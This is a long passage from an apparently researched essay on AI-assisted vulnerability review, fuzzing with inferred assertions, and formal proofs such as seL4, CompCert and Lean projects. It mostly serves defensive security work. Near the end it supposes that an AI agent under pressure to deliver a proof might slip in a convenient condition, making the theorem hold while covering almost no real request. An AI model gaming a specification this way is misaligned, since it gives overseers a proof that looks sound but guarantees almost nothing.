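The recall of 37.7% mentioned earlier comes from VulInstruct's main test, which used 838 functions from the PrimeVul benchmark, half of them vulnerable and half repaired. A detection counted only if GPT-5 judged that the explanation matched the real cause. VulInstruct ran on DeepSeek-V3 and had an F1 score of 45.0%. With the same model, GPTLens, a system of several cooperating agents, had a recall of 25.0% and an F1 score of 33.9%. The table compares VulInstruct with an ordinary request to reason step by step.

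| Model | Recall without rules | Recall with rules | Precision without rules | Precision with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.2% | 37.7% | 49.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.7% | 30.6% | 70.5% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.9% | 32.2% | 59.2% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.0% | 35.8% | 52.1% | 55.6% |

Recall rose for every model, by 4 to 26 percentage points. The gain was smallest for Claude Sonnet 4, the model that did best without the rules. Today's models are much stronger than these 2024 and 2025 models, so they may gain less.

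The wording of the rules mattered as well as their content. When Zhu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the retrieved CVE descriptions instead of rules derived from them, recall fell from 37.7% to 29.4%. In a manual comparison with DeepSeek-R1, the rules led to 33 more correct detections but also 11 more false alarms. Most of these false alarms concerned repaired functions, where the model recalled the rule but didn't recognise that the repair satisfied it.

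### Asking what the developer assumed

A reviewer can also write its own specification during the review. Liu and Böhme (2026) present a prompt called CREED in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*. It instructs the model to list what a function does, state what the developer must have assumed for the function to be safe, judge whether each assumption is reasonable, and work out when it would fail. The prompt contains no rules about particular weaknesses.

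One of Liu and Böhme's examples is a login function with the kind of timing flaw described at the beginning. The function returns the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password, so its developer evidently believed that an attacker couldn't tell the two cases apart. But it computes a password hash only if the user exists, so it takes longer in that case. The model found this flaw with the CREED prompt but not with any of the four methods they compared it with.

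All the methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and were tested on the same 50 functions, each containing a vulnerability disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026. CREED found 39 of the 50 flaws. Without CREED, the model found 34 with extended reasoning and a prompt to act as a security expert, and 27 with a similar prompt and no extended reasoning. CREED also reported fewer findings in total than the extended reasoning mode, 310 against 384.

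Every method received the same functions and none ran the code, so CREED's lead can't be explained by scope or an executable check. CREED's question is the most likely cause, although CREED also used about twice as many tokens as the extended mode. Removing any one step from the prompt cut the number of flaws found to between 30 and 33. Still, a lead of five flaws in 50 is small, and Liu and Böhme built the method they tested. Each function was also known to contain a flaw, so the reviewer didn't have to do the hard work of choosing where to look.

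Some misses show the limit of inferring a specification from code. CREED didn't recognise the risk when one application let a user without download permission share a file. This is a flaw only if that application's intended policy forbids it, so a better general question is unlikely to help. When Liu and Böhme added three agents to filter CREED's reports by debating them, the number of known flaws found fell from 39 to 18.

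### Turning a verdict of "safe" into an assertion

When an AI reviewer finds nothing suspicious in a function, it normally moves on, and nobody tests that verdict. CODE-AUGUR, a tool by Luo and colleagues, tries to test the verdict by making the agent write the assumption behind it as an assertion.

The Little CMS bug is an example. The library converts pixels between colour spaces, such as from red-green-blue to greyscale. Each pixel format declares a number of channels, and each colour space has its own number (three for red-green-blue, one for greyscale). If the two numbers differ, the code that unpacks the pixels reads the wrong bytes.

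The function that prepares a conversion calls a check that compares the colour models of the two. An agent reading this can reasonably conclude that the channel counts also match. It has then overlooked a branch that accepts a wildcard value, PT_ANY, without comparing anything. CODE-AUGUR has the agent add its conclusion to the source code:

```c
assert(fmt.channels == cs.channels);
```

CODE-AUGUR then rebuilds the program and runs a fuzzer on it. The assertions give the fuzzer extra feedback, such as whether an input reached an assertion and, for some numerical comparisons, how close the input came to violating it. The fuzzer keeps the inputs that get closer and varies them further. In the paper's walkthrough, the fuzzer produces a colour profile that declares 13 channels where the library expects one, and the assertion fails.

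Without the assertion, nothing visible would happen at this point, because the program only stores two numbers. The memory error comes later, when the program tries to read 13 values from a four-byte buffer, and only if the same input passes several other checks first. The assertion gives the fuzzer an earlier and easier target. When the assertion fails, an agent traces the mismatch to the later memory error, and CODE-AUGUR reports that error only if it can trigger it from outside the program.

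Luo and colleagues compared the tool with Claude Code and with Atlantis, which won a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran for automated bug-finding systems. One benchmark contains 39 flaws planted in nine projects for that competition. The other contains 24 flaws disclosed between February and April 2026, also in nine projects. Each review had up to four hours and $100 of model use. The table gives the known flaws that each tool reproduced and the additional bugs it found.

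| Benchmark and model | CODE-AUGUR | Claude Code | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 + 26 = 59 | 32 + 12 = 44 | 25 + 11 = 36 |
| Planted flaws, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 + 22 = 51 | 29 + 7 = 36 | 21 + 14 = 35 |
| Disclosed flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 + 50 = 58 | 10 + 26 = 36 | 9 + 20 = 29 |
| Disclosed flaws, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 + 40 = 49 | 8 + 11 = 19 | 8 + 2 = 10 |

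This is the basis for the paper's claim that CODE-AUGUR finds 34% to 370% more bugs. The 34% figure compares 59 bugs with 44. The 370% figure compares CODE-AUGUR with Atlantis on the disclosed flaws and leaves out two projects on which Atlantis failed to run.

Across the four rows, CODE-AUGUR and Claude Code each reproduced 79 of a possible 126 known flaws, so all of CODE-AUGUR's advantage comes from additional bugs. On the disclosed flaws with Sonnet, 37 of CODE-AUGUR's 50 additional bugs were in four versions of one program, the GPS software gpsd, so some bugs may be counted more than once. In the other eight projects, Claude Code found more in total, 33 to CODE-AUGUR's 19, mainly because it found 24 additional bugs in a single library.

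Luo and colleagues recorded which step first exposed each bug, but they did not run CODE-AUGUR with the assertions removed. Across the four rows, broken assertions exposed 75 of the 217 bugs, ordinary crashes during fuzzing exposed 41, and the agent's reading of the code exposed 101. Some of the 75 might have turned up anyway, so the count doesn't measure what the assertions added. The comparison with Atlantis, which also combines a fuzzer with language models, doesn't isolate the assertions' effect either, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

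Using Sonnet, an audit cost $45 on average with CODE-AUGUR and $16 with Claude Code, so a team could have run Claude Code nearly three times for the price of one CODE-AUGUR audit. Pooling the findings from those runs might have closed part of the gap, but the study didn't test this.

Outside the benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in seven open-source projects, and maintainers had confirmed or fixed 16 of them. Eleven were in gpsd. Others were access-control flaws that cause no crash, including two in the tunnelling tool chisel. For these, CODE-AUGUR looked for behaviour that violated its threat model, and the researchers checked by hand whether each one went against the developers' intent.

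### When the assertion is wrong

An inferred assertion can be too strict. Suppose an agent adds the ownership assertion to the download endpoint and the fuzzer logs in as an administrator. The assertion fails, even though the company may want administrators to read every report. CODE-AUGUR then asks a model whether the failure reveals a vulnerability or a mistaken assumption. If the assumption was mistaken, the agent rewrites the assertion and the fuzzer tries again.

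This step can go wrong in the other direction. A model that sees 13 channels compared with one, and no crash, might assume the wildcard is there to allow such differences, relax the assertion, and hide the bug. Assertions can also be too weak. If the agent had written only that neither count may exceed 16, the harmful profile would have passed. An assertion that the fuzzer fails to break within its time limit may still be false.

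*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a commentary on CODE-AUGUR, adds that a model that misunderstands a component will write its misunderstanding into the source code, where later readers may trust it. A mistake in the threat model is worse, because it misdirects every later step. The commentary also notes that the assertions are mostly simple, local conditions, such as limits on the size of a number, and that these don't add up to a guarantee about the whole program.

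Even a simple condition that turns out to be wrong can lead to the right repair. In gpsd, an agent assumed that the number of visible satellites never exceeds 184, the size of the array that stores them. More than ten parts of the program copied the satellite count directly from incoming data, so a crafted message could exceed the limit. The developers first restricted one loop that used the count, but the assertion still failed because the wrong count remained in memory for other loops to use. Over four months, they limited the count where it entered the program. They then learned that one type of receiver legitimately reports up to 230 satellites, and enlarged the array.

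### When people have already written the specification

The tools described so far infer what code should do from the code itself or from other projects. Some software has an official specification. The Ethereum blockchain, for example, runs on several independently written programs that must all follow the same protocol. *Beyond Code Reasoning* (Kamba, Murakami and Sannai, 2026) presents SPECA, a tool that turns such specifications into a list of properties and checks each program against them.

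In SPECA, the model tries to argue that a property holds and reports a finding where the argument fails. Kamba and colleagues chose this approach after early trials in which 88% of the findings from an open request to find bugs were false.

SPECA was tested on ten Ethereum implementations from a security contest in which human auditors had found 15 valid flaws. Claude Opus wrote the properties and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the code. With the properties Opus derived by itself, SPECA found 8 of the 15 flaws. After experts added seven more properties, it found all 15.

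The experts' contribution shows how much the result depends on the list of properties. The missing properties mostly concerned unusual mathematical cases and the rules for moving between protocol versions. Kamba and colleagues ran this test after the contest had ended, so whoever wrote the seven properties could have known which flaws the properties needed to catch. The 15 of 15 result is therefore good evidence that the model can find a flaw when it has the right property, but weak evidence that experts would think of every property needed.

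SPECA also found four bugs that no accepted contest entry had reported and that developers have since fixed. One was in a library that checks cryptographic proofs in batches. The protocol requires one step of the calculation to use a list without duplicates, but the code passed the original list, which could let a false proof through. The code looked normal, and a reviewer needed the protocol to see the mistake.

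A specification can also narrow what a reviewer looks for. In a separate test on 15 C and C++ projects, the older Claude Sonnet 4 reported 18 plausible bugs that weren't on the list of known ones, along with 13 false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported 12 plausible bugs and 6 false alarms. Kamba and colleagues attribute the difference to Sonnet 4.5, the stronger model, keeping more closely to the stated properties, while Sonnet 4 also examined neighbouring code and sometimes found real bugs there. If they are right, better models will follow a specification more closely but won't make up for what it omits.

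Errors in the list also cause false alarms. Of 16 false findings the researchers traced, eight came from properties that treated a trusted connection as open to attackers, two from a misreading of the protocol, and six from a misreading of the code.

### Narrowing the scope of a hardware review

The clearest evidence about scope comes from hardware, which AI reviewers can read much as they read software because chip designers describe circuits in code. In *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to move a cryptographic accelerator to a new type of card. The accelerator is a chip design that also stores secret keys, and it implements two standards meant to resist quantum computers. The researchers, who work at Lucid Motors and EYL, built both the new design and the process they evaluated.

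The design passed all 85 official test cases that it could run. None of the official cases for creating and checking signatures fitted its interface, so the researchers prepared 484 cases with known answers for those operations, and the design passed these too. Such tests check that correct input gives correct output, not that a chip rejects malformed input or keeps a secret. The original design had four flaws that these tests couldn't catch. Two were in the part that verifies signatures, which left out checks that only a malformed signature would fail. The other two were in the part that protects keys. Two components could use the same hashing circuit at the same time, and the attached computer could choose a nonce that the chip should have chosen itself. Either flaw could let a hostile computer recover a protected key.

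Park and colleagues then had fresh sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 review the code. Some sessions got a plain request, and others got a detailed prompt with a threat model, a viewpoint to adopt and a list of what the design was supposed to guarantee.

| Code to review | Flaw | Found with plain request | Found with detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named part of the original design | Each of the four known flaws | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
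| Whole original design | Shared hashing circuit | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Whole original design | Nonce chosen by the computer | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Whole original design | Missing check on a signature's hint field | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Whole original design | Unchecked coefficients in a signature | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| One named part of the new design | Planted key-protection flaws | 1 of 8 | 2 of 12 |
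| One named part of the new design | Planted signature flaws | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |

Across three versions of the prompt, 54 sessions reviewed a single named part, and every one found both flaws in its part. Reviews for the two signature flaws were unreliable when the part was not named, but naming it was enough for even the plain request to find both every time. Once the part was named, the detailed prompt added nothing.

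The detailed prompt did help with the whole design, but this isn't clean evidence that a better question improves the review. The prompt's list of guarantees pointed to both flawed parts, so it also showed the reviewer where to look. With only six sessions per prompt, the difference between 3 and 6 could also be chance.

Narrowing the scope is harder in practice than in this experiment, because the researchers chose the parts knowing where the flaws were. A company could review every part separately, which is practical when the median session takes six minutes, but it might miss flaws that span several parts. A narrow scope can also cause false alarms. Of 24 sessions on code without planted flaws, three produced a report of a conflict over the hashing circuit. A component outside the reviewed files prevents that conflict.

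### Planted flaws and the checks that caught them

Claude models had found the four original flaws during the project, so Park and colleagues also planted eight new ones, each a random one-line change. Reviewers found the four planted signature flaws in all 20 sessions but found the four key-protection flaws in only 3 of 20 sessions, even though they knew which part to examine.

The researchers suggest two reasons, which they didn't test. First, each original key-protection flaw was a missing mechanism, while each planted one changed a single term. Second, the planted key-protection flaws were 13 to 59 lines away from the comment stating the rule they broke, while three of the four signature flaws were right next to such a comment. If the second reason is correct, a written rule helps most when the reviewer reads it together with the code.

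Formal checks flagged all four key-protection flaws. One check tests whether any inputs can give the hashing circuit two users at once. A tool found a sequence of inputs that caused this conflict in the original design, in the third clock cycle after a reset. Two tools proved that the conflict can't happen in the repaired design.

The formal checks' perfect score on the planted flaws partly reflects how the test was built. Park and colleagues kept a planted key-protection flaw only if it made a formal check fail, and they added a check on the nonce for this experiment. The result shows that reviewers miss flaws that a suitable check catches, but not how many flaws the checks would miss, because those flaws couldn't enter the test.

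A similar problem affects the study's comparison of tests. To see whether a test worked, agents deliberately broke the code and ran the test again. The tests caught all 402 faults that agents wrote for the supporting software, because agents had to revise each test until it caught its fault. When the researchers then used a tool to change random bits in three hardware modules, the existing tests caught only 303 of 399 faults (76%).

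These figures concern different code, and the 100% was a condition for accepting the tests. In a smaller comparison on the same three modules, the tests caught 93%, 87% and 70% of the faults written by an agent, compared with 92%, 67% and 53% of the random ones. Of the 96 random changes that the tests missed, 19 were provably harmless, 22 provably had an effect, and the other 55 were undecided. The tests therefore caught between 80% and 93% of the random changes that had an effect.

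An agent looked at which random faults had escaped and wrote five new tests, taking the expected results from the official standard rather than the design. On 50 new random faults in one module, the share caught rose from 48% to 74%. In the other two modules, the gain was small or zero. This is the study's closest measure of what an executable check based on a written specification adds, because the code and the faults stayed the same.

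### Stability with and without a specification

Researchers have hardly measured whether a specification makes repeated reviews agree. Kamba and colleagues ran their tests once, and Luo and colleagues repeated their DeepSeek runs four times but give only the averages. A direct test would run one reviewer many times on the same code, with and without the specification, and compare the confirmed findings. Neef and colleagues recommend repeating any AI review because they found single runs unreliable, and that advice also applies to studies of specifications.

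There are reasons to expect written specifications to improve a review. A written threat model would stop a reviewer from trusting the callers of a package like `arpping` in one run and distrusting them in the next. In SPECA's results, 11 of the 15 flaws were each found through at least two properties, so a run that misjudged one property could still find the flaw through another. Assertions kept in the source code also give every later run the same starting point. But a reviewer that infers a new specification for each run may infer different ones, and its findings would then vary too.

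The hardware study repeated each review, which allows a rough comparison. When six plain reviews covered the whole design, modal agreement was 50% for one signature flaw and 83% for the other, an average of 67%. Reviews limited to the named part agreed completely. In this case, a narrower scope made the reviews both more complete and more stable.

Five review sessions found the four planted key-protection flaws 0, 1, 0 and 2 times, respectively. Modal agreement, the average share of sessions that gave the most common result for each flaw, was 85%, even though the prompts varied between sessions. This agreement comes almost entirely from reviewers missing the same flaws.

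## What would a formal proof settle, and what would it leave open?

In the hardware study, AI reviewers mostly agreed about the four planted key-protection flaws because they missed them, while formal checks flagged all four. An AI reviewer or a fuzzer examines some cases and offers no guarantee about the rest. A proof is an argument that covers every input. A proof assistant, which is a program such as Lean or Isabelle, checks each step by fixed rules and gives the same verdict on the same proof every time.

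Writing the proof can still be as unpredictable as any other AI task. Two agents may write very different proofs of the same property, or one may give up. But any proof of the property that the proof assistant accepts establishes the same theorem, no matter which agent wrote it or how many attempts it took. A failed attempt doesn't show whether the property holds, because the property may be false or the proof may just be hard to find. Rice's theorem means that no agent can settle the question for every program.

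### Proving that the endpoint stays in its folder

The download endpoint is small enough to show what a proof involves. The property is that, for every file name a visitor can send, the file that the server opens lies inside the public folder:

for every name: opens(name, path) ⇒ path is inside `/srv/reports`

The input `../../etc/passwd` refutes this for the original code. A developer might repair the code by working out the final path and checking that it begins with `/srv/reports`. That blocks the account list, and a tester who tried a few dozen similar attacks would probably be satisfied. But `../reports-old/payroll.pdf` still gets through, because it leads to `/srv/reports-old/payroll.pdf`, which also begins with `/srv/reports`. Anyone trying to prove the repair correct would get stuck here, because the proof has to show that any path beginning with those characters is inside the folder,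 which is false.

A slash at the end of the folder name fixes it:

```python
BASE = "/srv/reports/"

@app.get("/download")
def download(name):
    path = os.path.normpath(BASE + name)
    if not path.startswith(BASE):
        raise PermissionError
    return open(path).read()
```

`normpath` splits the text at its slashes and goes through the parts from left to right, keeping a list. It skips empty parts and single dots. When it meets `..`, it deletes the last part on the list, if there is one. It adds every other part to the end of the list. Finally, it joins the list with slashes. The proof has three steps.

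1. The list never contains an empty part, `.` or `..`. This is true at the start, when the list is empty, and each part either leaves the list alone, shortens it or adds an ordinary name. By induction it stays true however long the input is.
2. If the program reaches `open`, the path begins with `/srv/reports/`. No part contains a slash, so the first two parts must be `srv` and `reports`, and at least one more follows.
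3. The operating system starts at the root of the disk and enters `srv`, then `reports`. Each remaining part leads further down, since none of them is `..`, so the file is inside the folder.

The argument holds for infinitely many names without listing any of them. It depends on `normpath` working as described, so a full proof would have to cover that function's code too. The argument also leaves out several ways to attack the same endpoint.

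| What the property omits | Example | What could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic links, which redirect one path to another | `/srv/reports/latest.pdf` is a link to `/etc/passwd` | Follow all links before checking the path |
| A change between check and use | Another program swaps a report for such a link after the check and before `open` | Have the operating system check and open the file in one step |
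| Access rights | Alice requests `bob-march.pdf` | A second property about who owns each report |
| Install scripts | A package's `setup.js` reads the password file before the website starts | Limits on what an installer may do |

Links and last-moment changes break the third step, which assumes that entering a folder always leads down. The other two attacks leave every step valid, so the theorem remains true even when Alice reads Bob's report. These cases can be added to the property, but someone has to think of them first, and the proof then needs a model of the file system and of other programs running at the same time.

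### What verified systems have prevented

The longest record comes from seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Heiser (2026), a member of the university group that created it, describes its proofs in *seL4*. The main proof shows that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes. It took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Further proofs show that the specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability. An automatic check confirms that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. If the proofs' assumptions hold, no input can overflow a buffer in the kernel or crash it.

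The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those assumptions, which include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, correct management of the processor's caches, and working hardware. The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing, so it doesn't rule out kernel leaks similar to a login page that answers more slowly for real user names.

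seL4's security fixes have been in the places this list would suggest. Those in *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) concerned only unverified code or configurations, and so did the kernel crash in *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025). But *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), from July, describes a critical crash that also affected verified versions for 32-bit Arm processors. A program could ask the kernel to clean the cache for a page of memory that was no longer in use. The kernel didn't check for this, the processor raised a fault, and the whole system stopped. The proofs had missed it because they took the cache operations to be harmless.

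A later release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover, and the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting several of the problems. None of these flaws contradicts a completed proof.

CompCert, a verified C compiler, has a similar record. *Formally verified compilation*, a page by AbsInt, which sells CompCert, quotes a 2011 study that tested compilers on randomly generated programs and found errors in the middle stages of every compiler except CompCert. According to the CompCert website, in March 2026 it became the first compiler to earn certification credit for critical aircraft software, on a computer in ATR 42/72 aircraft. Its proof covers only the translation, so if a C program has a path traversal flaw, the executable will have the same flaw.

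Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a test of the program. A researcher removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had Claude attack the program for a weekend. In about 106 million fuzzing runs, Claude found no memory error in the verified code. It found two flaws outside that code.

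One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs at all. It trusted the file size stated in the archive, so a 156-byte file could make the program ask for more memory than the machine had and crash. The other was in Lean's own runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. If an attacker's file makes n equal to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps around:

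24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) ≡ 23 (mod 2⁶⁴)

The program then reserves 23 bytes and may write far more.

### Errors in the specification and in the proof tool

A specification can also be wrong. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) documents a case in libcrux, a cryptographic library that its maker, Cryspen, markets as verified. Symbolic Software sells competing expertise and is in an open dispute with Cryspen, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

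The library implements ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. One step takes a number y of d bits, multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the divisor before dividing and rounding down:

correct: ⌊(3329y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

in libcrux's specification: ⌊(3329y + 1664) / 2^d⌋

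The constant 1,664 belongs to the reverse step, which divides by 3,329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the correct answer is 0 and the specification gives 832. (Symbolic Software writes that the formulas disagree on every input, which is slightly too strong, since both give 0 for d = 11 and y = 0.)

The code that customers run used the correct formula, so it didn't match its specification. An attempt to prove that it did would have failed and exposed the mistake. But the project's build settings made the proof tool accept this part without checking it. For the same reason, nobody noticed a lemma elsewhere in the library that states that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed both parts as verified.

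The proof tool can fail too. Lean's `native_decide` shortcut runs compiled code and accepts the result instead of checking each step of the calculation. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw that the company's staff found in September while using GPT-5.6 to review code. If a program requested a tiny slice of a text at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. A user could therefore prove that a text was both empty and not empty. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, and Trail of Bits used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

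Lean's core checker was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days. A careful recipient could have spotted the false proof, because Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and here the list showed that the proof relied on the compiler. Anyone who accepts a proof from an AI agent should read that list and make sure nobody has switched off the checking.

### The argument that specifications don't exist

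Galois has sold formal verification for years, and its essay *Specifications Don't Exist* makes a strong case against expecting too much of it. The essay distinguishes work that is expensive from work that nobody knows how to do. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be enormously expensive, but people know what a compiler should do, and CompCert, a verified C compiler, shows that it is possible. Verifying a web browser is the second kind of work, because nobody could state the theorem to be proved.

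According to the essay, useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They describe behaviour at a clear boundary, their users agree on them, and they change little as the system evolves. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels fit this description and account for most of the famous successes of verification. The essay calls these kinds of software a tiny and unrepresentative niche.

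Its main example is the PDF format, which has an official standard and many working readers. Galois spent several years trying to formalise the format in a project for DARPA. PDF readers compete on how many documents they can open, so each one repairs faulty files in its own way. Most files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. Galois's specification matched neither what real readers do nor what everyone agreed they should do. So even a parser has a natural specification only if people agree on the format.

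Clients' intentions can be just as unclear. When Galois asks whether a system should allow some behaviour, the client often hasn't thought about it. When Galois reports that a system departs from its written description, the client may reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that the plan changed six months ago.

This argument is convincing about complete specifications, but security often needs much less. We can prove that the download endpoint reads only files in its folder without defining what a PDF is, and the essay gives memory safety in Rust as an example of a simple, useful specification. The disagreement is over how many attacks proving such narrow properties would prevent.

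### Cheaper proofs

Another Galois essay, *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, makes the opposite case. Mozilla's 423 security fixes in one month prompted it. According to the essay, defenders can't win by fixing flaws one at a time, but a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws before release. The labour involved has held verification back, and AI can now do much of it.

How much this changes depends on how the labour grows with the size of the program. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the newsletter A Strange Attractor, cites limited evidence that it grows with the square of the number of lines. Taking seL4 as 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, a project with an effort budget of E person-years and an AI speed-up of s could verify about

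n = 10,000 × √(E × s / 20) lines

The essay takes the effort E as 7,500, an estimate of the work that went into Linux by 2008. Without AI, that gives about 190,000 lines of verified code. A tenfold speed-up gives about 610,000 lines and a hundredfold speed-up about 1.9 million, while Linux now has about 40 million. Because effort grows with the square of program size, Heiser suggests dividing a program into independent modules. With k modules, the effort could in theory fall to 1/k of the original, though real modules need extra specifications for how they fit together.

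Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI greatly speeds up some proof tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combined a language model with Isabelle's own tools and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, where an earlier system had proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8%. However, people had already done a large part of the work by breaking the seL4 proof into these theorems. In June, Lean's developers (2026) quoted an engineer on Microsoft's SymCrypt library who said the team was verifying code faster than it could write it. They also described a 39,000-line proof about the checker that enforces memory rules in Move, a language for blockchain programs. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did the routine parts, but people still had to supply new proof strategies.

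Those models are already old. Later in the year, Anthropic completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits.

Formal proofs clearly take less and less labour. But cryptography, a compression format, a language checker and a microkernel are all in or near the group that *Specifications Don't Exist* calls naturally formalisable. Successes there don't yet test its prediction that people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck.

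Runtime Verification, another company that sells this work, replies that writing the specification is valuable in itself. Its *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) lists four breaches from one week and argues that in each, the code did what its developers had written. At Lovable, any user could read any other user's project, much as Alice can read Bob's report. At KelpDAO, thieves took $292 million after compromising a single outside verifier. Someone writing a specification has to name everyone the system trusts, which might have exposed these weak points. But the specification might instead have recorded them as accepted assumptions, and a proof would then have succeeded anyway.

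Engineers at Category Labs, which develops a blockchain, began formal work on a rule about account balances when they had only a design document. The work exposed a flaw in the rule before anyone wrote the code. Their first proof covered a mathematical model, and they later proved that the real C++ function matched it.

### Can AI write the specification too?

An AI agent can easily turn "downloads must stay in the reports folder" into Lean, but the resulting specification may look right and still rule out too little. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on the subject, contains an unintended example of this problem. Its automatic test for a sorting function checks only that each number in the output is no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list would pass, and so would Zeller's faulty program, which turned 11 and 14 into 0 and 11.

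The same thing can happen with proofs. An endpoint that refuses every request satisfies the folder property. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. That would also be true of a program that never compressed anything, so the project needs its other proofs about the compression format.

An agent under pressure to deliver a proof could also add a convenient condition, such as "provided that the name contains no dots". The theorem would then hold even for the original, vulnerable endpoint, because the condition excludes `..`. The condition also excludes `march.pdf`, so the theorem would cover almost no request a customer would make.

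Several checks can catch such mistakes:

- Reviewers can break the program on purpose, for example by removing the final slash from `BASE`, and see whether the proof fails. If it still goes through, the specification is too weak.
- They can require a second theorem about useful behaviour, such as that a request for an existing report returns its contents.
- They can look for ordinary inputs that the theorem's conditions exclude.
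- They can compare the specification with what the running program does.

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes the last approach, which grades AI-written specifications against recordings of a real system. This works well for catching specifications that misdescribe the software, but its use for security is limited because the software may be insecure. If the website currently sends Bob's report to Alice, the recordings will include that, and a specification that forbids it will score worse than one that allows it.

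Someone entitled to decide what the company wants therefore has to approve the specification. Most such people can't read Lean, so an agent could ask them about specific cases, such as whether Alice may download `bob-march.pdf` and whether an administrator may. A second person who can read the formal statement should confirm that it implies the same answers. After that, the agent writing the proof should not have permission to change the statement.

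Even for seL4, nobody has yet proved that the kernel's formal specification guarantees the behavior its English manual leads programmers to expect (Sison 2026, *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*). The first such proofs are nearly finished, 17 years after the kernel's main proof.

### Partial guarantees

Some guarantees, such as memory safety, need no decision from the owner because nearly everyone wants them. The Rust compiler provides most of memory safety by rejecting code that could misuse memory. Programmers can switch off some of these checks by marking code as "unsafe", and Lean's developers attribute about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software to such code. A Google team is building Anneal, a tool that lets programmers or their AI agents write a Lean specification next to each piece of unsafe code and prove that the code meets it.

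The benefit of proving memory safety depends heavily on the program. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts memory errors at 70% of all security vulnerabilities. In NOVA's scan of open-source projects, memory and calculation errors were only 4%, probably because many of the projects used languages such as PHP and Java, which manage memory automatically. Proving memory safety could remove most of the serious flaws from an old C library, but would not help with the download endpoint.

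A system can also limit what a component can do, without proving anything about the component's code. In seL4, a program can reach a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that grants access to that one object. If the company ran `setup.js` in a compartment with no capability for the password file or the network, the kernel's proofs would cover any program run there, including the harmful version that a server sends the day after a sandbox test. Nobody would need to review the script to know that it can't steal the passwords. At a hacking conference in 2021, DARPA invited visitors to take over a drone protected in this way. According to Heiser, nobody succeeded, although a short public contest is a modest test.

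The limits on the package have to apply after installation too. If `setup.js` may write to its own folder, it can leave code there that the website later runs with the website's full permissions. So the PDF package needs its own compartment when it runs, with access only to the report it is converting. If the company uses one compartment for all customers, the package can still copy Bob's figures into Alice's file without breaking any rule that the kernel enforces.
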